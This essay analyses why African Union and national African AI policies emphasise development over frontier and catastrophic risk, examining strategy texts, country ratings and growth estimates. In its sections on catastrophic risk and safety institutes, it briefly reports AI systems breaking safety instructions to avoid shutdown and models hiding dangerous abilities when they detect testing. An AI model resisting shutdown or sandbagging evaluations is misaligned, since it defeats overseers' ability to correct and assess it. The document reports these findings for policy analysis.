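# Why African continental AI policy puts development before frontier and catastrophic risk

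## What are frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and who makes AI policy for Africa?

The African Union (AU), whose 55 member states cover the whole of Africa, endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. Several African governments also have national strategies, beginning with Mauritius in 2018. These governments mostly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a means of development. They want it to raise harvests, extend health care and schooling and create jobs for a young population, and they want more of the data and machinery behind it under African control. They pay far less attention to the possibility that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, a danger that preoccupies many researchers in the countries where the most advanced AI is developed.

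### Frontier AI

An AI model is a computer program that learns how to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on general-purpose models, which can use what they have learned to write essays and computer code, make pictures or answer medical questions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, defines the term just as loosely, as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is therefore ordinary now.

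To build such a model, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Both stages require compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

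Few companies can pay for this. At the end of 2026, the leading models come from US firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as their nearest rivals. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so frontier development is probably even more concentrated. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else, Africa included. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Leading models now also work as agents, planning and carrying out tasks with software tools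 and little supervision. By one estimate, the length of the programming tasks they can finish doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, figures from July understate what models can do in December. The same models still invent facts at times, and they do worse in languages with little digital text.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility of sudden or very large harm, such as mass casualties, the collapse of critical services or a loss of human control over AI systems. Existential risk is catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a country's electricity and mobile payments for a month would be catastrophic but not existential. Much of the public argument is about extinction, although smaller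 disasters like this one are easier to imagine.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by their cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. For example, a person with little training might use a model to help make a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. The tests did not show that the models do give such help, and it remains hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of the materials, would still stop an amateur.

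Malfunctions are failures of a system to do what its developer or user intended, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong advice. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. An agent with access to a company's computers might, for instance, work around every attempt to switch it off. Researchers have seen small versions of this in the laboratory, where AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time were not capable enough to cause a real loss of control, though they were getting better at the relevant skills. Half a year later, the United Nations panel instead emphasised that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and that cases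 of agents violating instructions are accumulating. The two judgements are compatible, but they are not fully independent, since the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel.

Systemic risks need neither a villain nor a fault. They come from very many people and firms using AI that works. If companies everywhere handed their routine office work to AI within a few years, the loss of wages and taxes could overwhelm a country even though every system did its job. Economists disagree about how likely this is; some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think that employment and wages could fall a long way. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harm from the most powerful general-purpose models.)

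Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, including biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation, sexual deepfakes (most of which target women), and exploitative work labelling training data. Many of them fit the same three causes. For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice is malicious use, as a biological attack would be. Present harms differ from catastrophic risks in scale and evidence. Researchers can find the victims of present harms and count them at least roughly, but for many catastrophic risks they have only laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical argument. Governments therefore face what both groups of experts call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting for proof may leave them to act too late.

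Experts have to some extent divided the subject along this line. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel, which covers both kinds. The panel's summary discusses AI-generated images of child abuse and possible catastrophic outcomes in consecutive paragraphs.

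### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's opened in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute, and helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Staff at an institute might set a model to look for exploitable flaws in software, or spend weeks trying to write prompts that get past the model's safeguards. They might also run an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, say, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps. These institutes generally test, publish and advise, and leave licensing and bans to other authorities.

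Governments have reason to want their own testers. The United Nations panel found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Testing also gets harder as models improve. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, and may therefore hide dangerous abilities during testing.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel's members suggest national and regional safety institutes as one way to acquire it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have some part in the international science, since each nominated a representative to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. That advisory panel comments on drafts but does not run tests.

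### How the African Union makes policy

The AU works mostly through agreement among governments, and it has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act, a law that applies in every member state. Its highest body is the Assembly, where heads of state and government decide by consensus or vote. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, usually of foreign affairs, ranks below the Assembly. The African Union Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat, and the Assembly elects its chairperson for four years.

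*Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023), by the research group Amani Africa, shows that the Commission has more influence than its formal role of serving the governments suggests. The Commission often sets the agenda, writes the drafts and convenes the meetings, and the Executive Council or the Assembly then accepts, changes or rejects what it proposes. Its statutes also give it the task of drafting common African positions and coordinating member states in international negotiations. A committee of the ministers responsible for the subject usually considers the Commission's draft before it goes to the Executive Council. Ministers for communications and information technology did this for the AI strategy, as the African Union announced at the time.

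Agenda 2063, the African Union's (AU) fifty-year development plan, provides the framework for such proposals. It has seven "aspirations", the first of which is a prosperous Africa with inclusive growth and sustainable development. The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) includes a table that matches AI to these aspirations.

The Executive Council endorsed the Continental Strategy in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18–19 July 2024. Implementation runs from 2025 to 2030. The AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for preparing national strategies, governance frameworks and funding. A review is scheduled for 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

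Continental AI policy does not bind AU member states. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes a strategy as an aspirational, long-term plan that a government may later carry out through legislation. The Continental Strategy leaves member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for implementing it through their own national strategies. Even a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and ratification can take a long time. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data in 2014, but member states put off ratifying it for about ten years.

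Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the AU meant the Continental Strategy mainly as an instrument of governance. They cite a speech to the Executive Council in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission, presented the strategy as an advocacy text for African negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. The speech is good evidence of why the strategy appeared when it did. But its description of the strategy fits less well with a timetable that runs to 2030, or with the Executive Council's request that member states support implementation. The strategy was probably both a negotiating paper and a loose template for national policy.

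Binding rules therefore have to come from national governments, and few have started on them. In 2025, close to a dozen African countries had AI strategies or policies, but Yilma and Wodajo found public proposals for AI legislation in only two, Ethiopia and Morocco.

Alarm about frontier AI has grown during the first phase of the Continental Strategy. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of their more capable models. When the United Nations (2026) released its panel's report on 1 July, Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks to "our species". Eight of the panel's forty members come from African states, so the warning did not come only from rich countries,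 though members serve as individuals and need not endorse every point. Some Africans already use these models, although early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues put adoption at probably below 10% across much of the continent. AI's own developers call it dangerous, but the continent's common policy discusses it mainly as a means of growth.

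## How far do African policy documents put development first?

The 63-page Continental Strategy is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". In the foreword, the African Union divides its approach into five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. The Strategy later lists six, with governance and regulation as a separate area. It also sets out fifteen action areas, which make these broad aims more specific. The table groups the action areas by main purpose, though some of the placements are debatable.

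| Main purpose | Action areas | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | AI in public services; AI in sectors such as farming, health and education; AI in private firms; start-ups | 4 |
| Capabilities | Data and computing infrastructure; skills; research | 3 |
| Investment | Public and private money for AI | 1 |
| Risk | Governance and regulation; information integrity and media literacy; ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security | 4 |
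| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; a part in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions | 3 |

Eight of the AU's action areas concern benefits, capabilities or investment, and four concern risk. This count treats information integrity as a risk area because most of that passage deals with disinformation and hate speech. The AU lists it under capabilities, which would make the count nine to three. One could also count global governance as risk, and the partnerships as investment, since their purpose is to raise money and technical help. Development has more action areas under each of these counts. The AU also gives about nine pages to benefits and seven to capabilities, compared with four to minimising risk and three to governance. Risk clearly gets less attention, but a quarter of the action areas concern it, so it is not neglected.

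Some of the risk chapter is also development policy. Half of it covers gender, inclusion and diversity, and there the AU promises to support AI in African languages and AI businesses led by women. The AU counts it as a harm if a chatbot works badly in Hausa or Amharic, because that excludes their speakers.

In its strategy, the AU puts dollar figures on the benefits of AI but none on the risks, and it does not check the figures very closely. It quotes an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, or 6% of the continent's GDP. But elsewhere it puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, and 6% of that is only about $200 billion. The AU also expects $110–220 billion a year from generative AI. That is 5% of a worldwide estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, and the AU gives no reason for choosing 5%. It acknowledges that evidence on AI's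 social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

### What the AU means by risk and safety

The African Union sorts the main risks of AI into four groups. The environmental risks are carbon emissions, the fresh water that data centres use for cooling, and electronic waste. "System-level" risks are biased decisions and breaches of privacy. "Structural" risks include a wider gap between men and women, job displacement, unequal access to AI, and threats to intellectual property. "Risks to African values" include disinformation, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance, foreign AI that weakens national sovereignty, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

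Almost everything on the AU's list is a present harm. The AU describes even job displacement as a problem of unemployment and inequality in vulnerable industries, not as a possible catastrophe. The list does not mention biological weapons, the collapse of critical services or loss of control.

A later passage of about two pages covers "AI safety and security", but uses the words more narrowly than an AI safety institute would. The AU considers a system safe and secure if malicious outsiders cannot get into it, it leaks no data, and its operators quickly find and isolate any breach. This is a definition of good cybersecurity, and a model that behaved dangerously with no intruder involved would still meet it. *AI and Security in Africa* (Enwereazu, 2025) likewise found that the security content centres on unauthorised access, misinformation and hate speech, with little detail on how to make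 AI systems transparent.

The AU then goes beyond its own definition and names threats to the digital sphere, to political systems and societies, and to physical security. It took these three headings, and much of the wording, from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which it cites in a footnote. That document accompanied a paper on frontier AI that Britain published before hosting the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The AU added illegal surveillance and technology-enabled gender-based violence to the British examples of digital threats, such as fraud and cyber-attacks. It also added military systems, which the British analysts had deliberately excluded.

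The strategy's omissions are more telling. It leaves out the annex's entry on "weapon instruction", in which the UK government warned that generative AI could assemble knowledge for attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, though the attacker would still have to obtain components and practical skill. It also omits the warnings about "technological surprise", meaning threats that nobody has foreseen, and about relying on supply chains that a few firms control. The last omission is odd because the AU is so concerned with dependence on foreign technology.

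The annex did not cover loss of control. According to the UK government's press release for the whole set, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the main discussion paper covered that subject, together with misuse and harms to society. The AU cited only the annex, which was the part closest to its existing concerns. The British analysts looked no further than 2025 in the annex, and they thought it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate hacking by then. The AU's list of threats was therefore based on a forecast whose period was more or less over when implementation began.

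In the strategy's most dangerous scenario, which is the AU's own, a military AI system wrongly predicts a conflict and one side raises its readiness. The other side's system classifies this as a threat and raises that side's readiness too, which seems to confirm the original prediction. After describing this scenario, which could end in catastrophe, the AU calls for more research.

### The clause on existential risk

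African continental policy does mention existential risk. In its recommendations on global governance, the African Union gives its Commission the job of leading Africa's part in international debates, including those on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

However, the AU gives existential risk only one line and does not explain what the risks are. None of the eight actions listed beneath the recommendations concerns them. Those actions cover training diplomats, holding workshops, setting up a web portal for major events and bidding to host meetings. The AU seems to regard existential risk as a debate among other people that Africans should join, and it assigns nobody in Africa to study whether the danger is real.

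A few other proposals could also apply to frontier AI. The AU calls for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, and asks member states for rules on the safety of advanced and complex systems. It also wants incentives for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The boldest proposal is a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to develop large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. As written, this comes close to approval before development, but frontier developers are based elsewhere and seem to have little reason to apply.

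### What became of the promises

The AU promised in its strategy to create an annual conference and a centre of excellence, both on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security. As of late 2026, only the expert group clearly exists.

The AU Peace and Security Council, the fifteen-member body that deals with conflicts on the continent, asked for the AU Advisory Group on AI in June 2024, a month before ministers endorsed the strategy. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, an entry in its online repository, the members include regional representatives, AU departments, UN bodies and think tanks. They serve for four years and report every six months on matters such as cybersecurity, misinformation, early warning of conflict and the ethics of military AI. *Peace Dividends* (2025), an African Union newsletter, describes the group's inaugural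 meeting. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), adopted on 16 April, the Council noted progress on a policy brief and told the Commission to speed up work on a larger study and a Common African Position on AI, peace and development, neither of which was ready.

At the same meeting, the African Union Peace and Security Council directed the Commission to "explore" an African Centre of Excellence on Artificial Intelligence, a much earlier step than designating one. The proposed centre would deal with AI in general, including research, training and policy coordination. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a more specialised body that opened outside the AU, a laboratory at the University of Cape Town supported by Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office.

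There is no public sign that the AU has held the annual conference. The nearest equivalent was a two-day cybersecurity meeting in Addis Ababa in June 2026. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) names the commission and the Ethiopian Cybersecurity Association as the conveners. The AU can evidently convene people on AI when it wants to, since it helped organise a high-level dialogue on AI in May 2025. The AU reported that participants there declared AI a strategic priority and committed to building infrastructure, datasets, compute and skills, partly to reduce risks to society. The first phase of the strategy runs to the end of 2026, though, so the centre is only just becoming late.

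### How national policies differ

The continental document might not reflect the priorities of the governments behind it. The best comparison so far is Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which examines two sets of texts. The first is 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the AU. The second is national AI strategies and policy frameworks, along with the AU's own. Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full and coded it by hand for its tone and for how much weight it gave to development and to safety.

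They distinguish "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term, fairly tractable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns longer-term risks as AI grows more capable: power concentrating in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. (The AU uses "structural" differently, for risks such as gender inequality.) The distinction is useful but does not match the one between present harms and catastrophic risk. For example, if an amateur made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the result would be a sudden catastrophe that does not clearly fit either category.

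Their ratings for safety, with the tone of each strategy and their label for each government's public statements, were as follows.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in statements | Posture in statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
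| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
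| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low | Development champion |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |

The emphasis on development hardly varies. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in every strategy and in every government's statements except Morocco's, where it was medium. The specific goals do vary, though. Nigeria connects AI with its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent, and Senegal ties AI to its national development plan. The countries differ more on safety, with six of the thirteen national strategies rated low and six rated medium-high or high. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk. Kenya's discusses data colonialism (the extraction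 of Africans' data for the profit of foreign firms) and the power of large platforms.

Morocco is the only country whose strategy and statements both rate high on safety. Iluobe and Selvan judge that it has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African state, but they quote no Moroccan text, so it is unclear whether "advanced AI" means frontier models or just recent ones. Morocco also chaired the Peace and Security Council's first ministerial meeting on AI in March 2025, according to Aldar's *FM Calls for AI that Serves Peace, Security, Sustainable Development in Africa*.

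Ethiopia's AI strategy rates medium-high on safety, but the country's public statements rate low. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with a remark by Ethiopian prime minister Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". In February 2026, the AU's heads of state named him the union's champion for AI and digital health.

These ratings are rough, so the difference between "medium" and "medium-high" means little, though the difference between Morocco and Zambia probably means something. Iluobe and Selvan report no check on whether two people reading the same text would give it the same score. Their introduction gives the number of national strategies as twelve, but they list and rate thirteen. The thirty-five statements are spread over eleven bodies, about three each, and all come from occasions where AI was the main topic. Problems of language and translation also kept some material out.

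Iluobe and Selvan rate the AU medium-high on safety, although they find that long-term risk is peripheral to the Continental Strategy. Their safety score covers ethics, governance and risk management of every kind, so a government can earn a high mark with privacy rules alone. They planned to record proximate and structural safety separately, but the published tables have a single column for both. Readers therefore cannot check country by country the finding that matters most here, that structural risks are largely missing.

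Iluobe and Selvan also go too far in concluding that structural risks seemingly get no attention at all in existing frameworks. The AU's line on existential risk is a small exception. A larger one is the concentration of power, which Iluobe and Selvan count as a structural risk and which African governments discuss a good deal under the name of sovereignty. Examples include Kenya's worry about platforms and the AU's complaint that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. The documents do lack the part of structural safety that concerns the behaviour of very capable systems.

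The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which summarises a separate research paper, provides an outside check on the ratings. It reports that only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa show meaningful activity on AI safety, and all five rate medium or better in Iluobe and Selvan's table. Nigeria and Ethiopia also rate well in the table but are missing from the Cape Town list, which fits Iluobe and Selvan's warning that language about safety probably exceeds the capacity to act on it. Their sample also makes the continent look better than it is, since most African states have no AI strategy.

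### The AU's language since 2017

The AU was once much more excited about very powerful AI. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, examined how 99 AU documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 described AI. Early ones called it "the last invention of humanity". In 2017 the AU even wrote about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area. It treated this prospect, which alarms many safety researchers, as a matter of industrial policy and expected it to bring "full integration of all industries and maximum value creation".

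The AU's tone was changing by 2019, when it proposed a working group and a common African stance. By 2021 it was writing about an app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs. It turned to harms later, warning from 2022 that AI and mass data collection threatened journalists and freedom of expression. In 2024 it reported that warring parties in Libya routinely used autonomous weapons and that the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab was flying drones to watch AU troops. That year it also called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

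Turobov quotes the documents but does not count how often each theme occurs, and most of the 99 documents are general digital policies or communiqués that cover AI among other subjects. His study is therefore better evidence of a change in vocabulary than of how much attention each theme receives. It does show that the AU's concern with security extends beyond petty crime. Armed drones in the hands of insurgents are a grave danger, although they do not require a frontier model.

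Later statements continue in the same direction. In March 2025 the chairperson of the AU Commission warned that unchecked AI would amplify existing threats through disinformation, cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons (African Union, 2025). In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) compared the Peace and Security Council's three meetings on AI and saw the beginning of a turn to realism in the most recent one, held in April 2026. They want the Council to pay more attention to drone warfare, data centres' energy and water use, jobs and biometric surveillance. Even they do not list loss of control over advanced AI as a gap.

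Their word "realism" only partly fits the communiqué. In it, the African Union Peace and Security Council expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations and the use of AI as a weapon. In the same paragraph, it turned to the gap between Africa and other regions in electricity, computing power, data and expertise, and called for more African capacity. It also asked for AI in African languages, a fund for infrastructure and start-ups, data localisation and the disclosure of source code. Although the council deals with war and peace, much of its answer to the dangers of AI is that Africa should have more AI of its own. It endorsed "meaningful human control", but in connection with the laws of war. The communiqué did not mention the existential risks that the AU had raised in 2024.

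The most recent addition is narrower still. *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 1 November 2026) reports that the AU wants countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their plans on women, peace and security.

### Is the emphasis peculiarly African?

Governments elsewhere also put AI's benefits first. The African Union counted 67 countries that produced national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023 and found that the strategies mostly concern private firms, competitiveness, research and skills. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. Even in the annex from which the AU borrowed its list of threats, the UK government worried that excessive public anxiety could stop people from adopting generative AI and deprive the country of some of its benefits.

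The AU does differ from other governments in writing about agriculture, health care and cultural renaissance rather than competitiveness, and it gives unusual weight to languages, heritage and sovereignty. Turobov thinks it also pays more attention than many regions to the damage AI can do to the press and to democracy, so it may well be more worried than average about those harms.

The European Union has its AI Act, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. The Southeast Asian guide is the closer parallel to the AU's strategy because it is also a regional document meant to establish common principles among member states. Britain is the clearest contrast. It promoted AI eagerly, but it also had officials draw on intelligence assessments to study whether AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and it set up an institute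 to test the models. The AU does no comparable work on these risks, and neither do most governments. Iluobe and Selvan rated no strategies from Latin America or Southeast Asia, so their scores cannot show whether African governments say less about catastrophic risk than others in a similar position.

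## Why do African governments treat AI first as a means of development?

A government can believe that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe and still spend its money on something else. African governments have several reasons to put development first, some much better than others. Foreign donors, technology companies and a few very large growth forecasts have also pushed them in that direction.

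### Scarce money and scarce officials

Money and staff assigned to frontier AI are unavailable for other needs, and in much of Africa those needs are urgent. When the World Bank and the African Development Bank began a campaign in 2024 to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, nearly 600 million had none. Many who have a connection face frequent power cuts. The African Union's Continental Strategy puts internet use at 40% of the population in 2023, up from 20% in 2015, though it later puts it at half. More recent estimates from the International Telecommunication Union are slightly below 40%.

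Budgets are also under pressure. The IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast in April that growth in sub-Saharan Africa would slip from 4.5% in 2025 to 4.3% in 2026. War in the Middle East has made fuel and fertiliser more expensive, and foreign aid is falling. A health minister who has just lost donor money for malaria drugs will be reluctant to pay for research on rogue AI.

Much of what governments call AI policy would be worth doing without AI. Kenya's AI plans, for example, include a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027 (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). Kenyans will still have this network if AI disappoints. It already reaches all 47 counties, and the current phase extends it to 1,450 sub-counties.

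But opportunity cost is a weaker justification than it seems. These governments have already decided to spend money on AI, so funding for safety need not come from a clinic's budget. Employing five people to follow frontier AI full-time would cost a tiny fraction of what a fibre network costs. The shortage of qualified officials is probably a greater constraint, because the few who understand AI are also needed to write the national strategy, advise other ministries and negotiate abroad.

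### What one country can change

Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits, including countries that paid nothing. Suppose a country with 0.1% of the world's population, roughly Sierra Leone's share, spends $1 million on safety research worth $10 million to the world. Its share of the benefit is $10,000. If it instead spends the $1 million on language data or training worth $2 million to its own citizens, they benefit 200 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they could change a lot without closing the gap. A small state also has no frontier developer to inspect or license.

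The argument is weaker when countries act together. Africa has about 18% of the world's population, so with the same invented numbers the continent's share of the benefit would be $1.8 million. That is more than the research would cost and nearly as much as the language data would bring. Sierra Leone's good reason for not funding research on controlling advanced AI is therefore much weaker for the African Union.

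The argument also applies only to prevention. If a government prepares its hospitals to keep working through a cyber-attack, its own country gets most of the benefit, even if it can do little about the attacker's AI model.

Some officials might answer that development is the way to gain influence, because other governments will listen to a country once it has engineers, data and companies. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) observes that countries with less AI capacity have had limited ability to shape international rules. Their argument is plausible, but building this capacity could take decades, and others are writing the rules now.

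### Languages without data

AI models learn a language from examples, so they do badly in languages with little digital text or speech, known as low-resource languages. Africans speak about two thousand languages, and most are low-resource. A farmer who speaks only Dholuo gets little from a chatbot that works best in English, and because she doesn't use it, she produces no data that could improve it. Speech matters as much as text because many of the people governments most want to reach cannot read. The African Union hopes AI translation will let them use public services.

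The missing data can be cheap to collect. By 2025 African Next Voices, a project in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, including Dholuo, Hausa and isiZulu. Speakers talked about everyday matters such as farming, health and school. Developers can use recordings like these, with transcripts, to train speech-to-text software. The Gates Foundation gave the project $2.2 million. If that covered the full cost, it came to about $120,000 per language, or $240 per hour of speech. Frontier models cost far more, so language data is one of the few parts of AI development that most governments can afford.

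Five hundred hours per language is still not much compared with the 680,000 hours, most of it English, that OpenAI used to train Whisper, a speech-recognition system from 2022. But a modest tool can be useful. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, reports that AI advice for farmers, some of it sent by text message, has already raised yields and incomes by double-digit percentages. Those gains come from particular projects, and a national programme might do worse. Governments have still noticed the opportunity, and Diplomatic Courier names Nigeria and Rwanda among the countries working on models that include local languages.

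### Cocoa, copper and data

African countries have long exported raw materials such as cocoa and bought back finished goods such as chocolate. Many officials fear that data will follow the same pattern, with African users and data workers supplying it, foreign companies training models on it, and Africans then paying to use those models. The African Union therefore wants AI on the continent to depend mainly on African public and private investment, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities".

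The comparison between data and cocoa is only partly right. A chocolate maker uses up the cocoa, but a foreign company that trains a model on Hausa recordings leaves them intact for a Nigerian company to use too. Africa can still lose income and control. A foreign provider could raise its prices or withdraw a service, either by choice or on its government's orders. Schindler and colleagues list dependence on foreign AI tools and data infrastructure as a risk of adopting AI, and they warn that cloud services and specialised chips may stay expensive and controlled by a few suppliers.

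Digital sovereignty also conflicts with inclusion. The quickest way to get a good chatbot in Hausa is probably to give Hausa data to Google or OpenAI, which would help Hausa speakers a lot without increasing Nigerian control. The AU has not resolved this conflict. It says that African money should come first, but it also plans to seek funds and technical help from abroad and asks foreign partners to support African datasets and compute.

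### Votes and jobs

Politicians can take credit for opening a data centre or announcing a training scheme, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that did not happen, and the people it would have killed do not know who they are. Jobs, by contrast, have wide public support. Afrobarometer, which polls people in more than thirty African countries, regularly finds employment and health care near the top of the problems people want their governments to solve.

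There is less evidence on attitudes to AI. In a survey of 47 countries published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, people in emerging economies, including Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, trusted AI more and felt more positive about it than people in rich countries did. Online polls like this miss the many Africans without internet access, and general optimism does not show how people would feel about catastrophic risk if someone explained it to them. Still, many voters probably welcome a president's promise of growth through AI.

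Elections cannot be the whole explanation, because leaders who have little to fear from them say the same. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports a July speech in Geneva by Paul Kagame, who won the 2024 presidential election with 99% of the vote. He said that by 2050 Africa would have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce, and called for investment in young people who build AI. Any government with so many young people needs jobs for them if it wants to stay in power.

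### Where the $1.5 trillion came from

These arguments all depend on hopes of growth, but the AU's headline figure for that growth cannot be right. The AU says $1.5 trillion is 6% of Africa's GDP, which it puts at $3.4 trillion. The correct share is 44%, so the dollar figure and the percentage seem to come from different calculations.

The AU cites PwC's 2017 report *Sizing the prize*, published five years before ChatGPT. PwC estimated that AI could make the world economy $15.7 trillion larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The report has no separate figure for Africa. The nearest is $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, for "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets" together, and these figures imply a combined GDP of about $21 trillion. The AU's 6% is almost certainly this 5.6%, rounded up.

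The $1.5 trillion figure for Africa was probably calculated as a tenth of the world total of $15.7 trillion, which is $1.57 trillion. The African Union's draft of May 2024 gave both figures in one sentence and put the African gain at "8 or 6%" of GDP. By July, the AU had removed the "8" but kept the $1.5 trillion. In another chapter of the final text, the AU mentions estimates of what Africa would gain by capturing "just 10% of the global AI market". The German software company SAP (2025) says Africa would gain $1.5 trillion if it captured that 10%.

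The condition is very hard to meet. UKTIN's *GSMA report highlights AI potential in certain sectors in Africa* puts Africa's share of the AI market at 2.5%, a figure from the mobile operators' association GSMA. With that share, the same method yields about $390 billion. According to BCG's *Scaling Up Africa’s AI Future*, the whole Global South, meaning the poorer countries of every continent, will receive only about 10% of AI's contribution to the world economy, so Africa would have to take all of that to meet the condition.

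PwC's figures are for the single year 2030, so spreading the $1.5 trillion over seven years doesn't make the AU's sentence correct, even though it gives about 6% of GDP a year. PwC also asked readers to treat the figures as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as a growth forecast.

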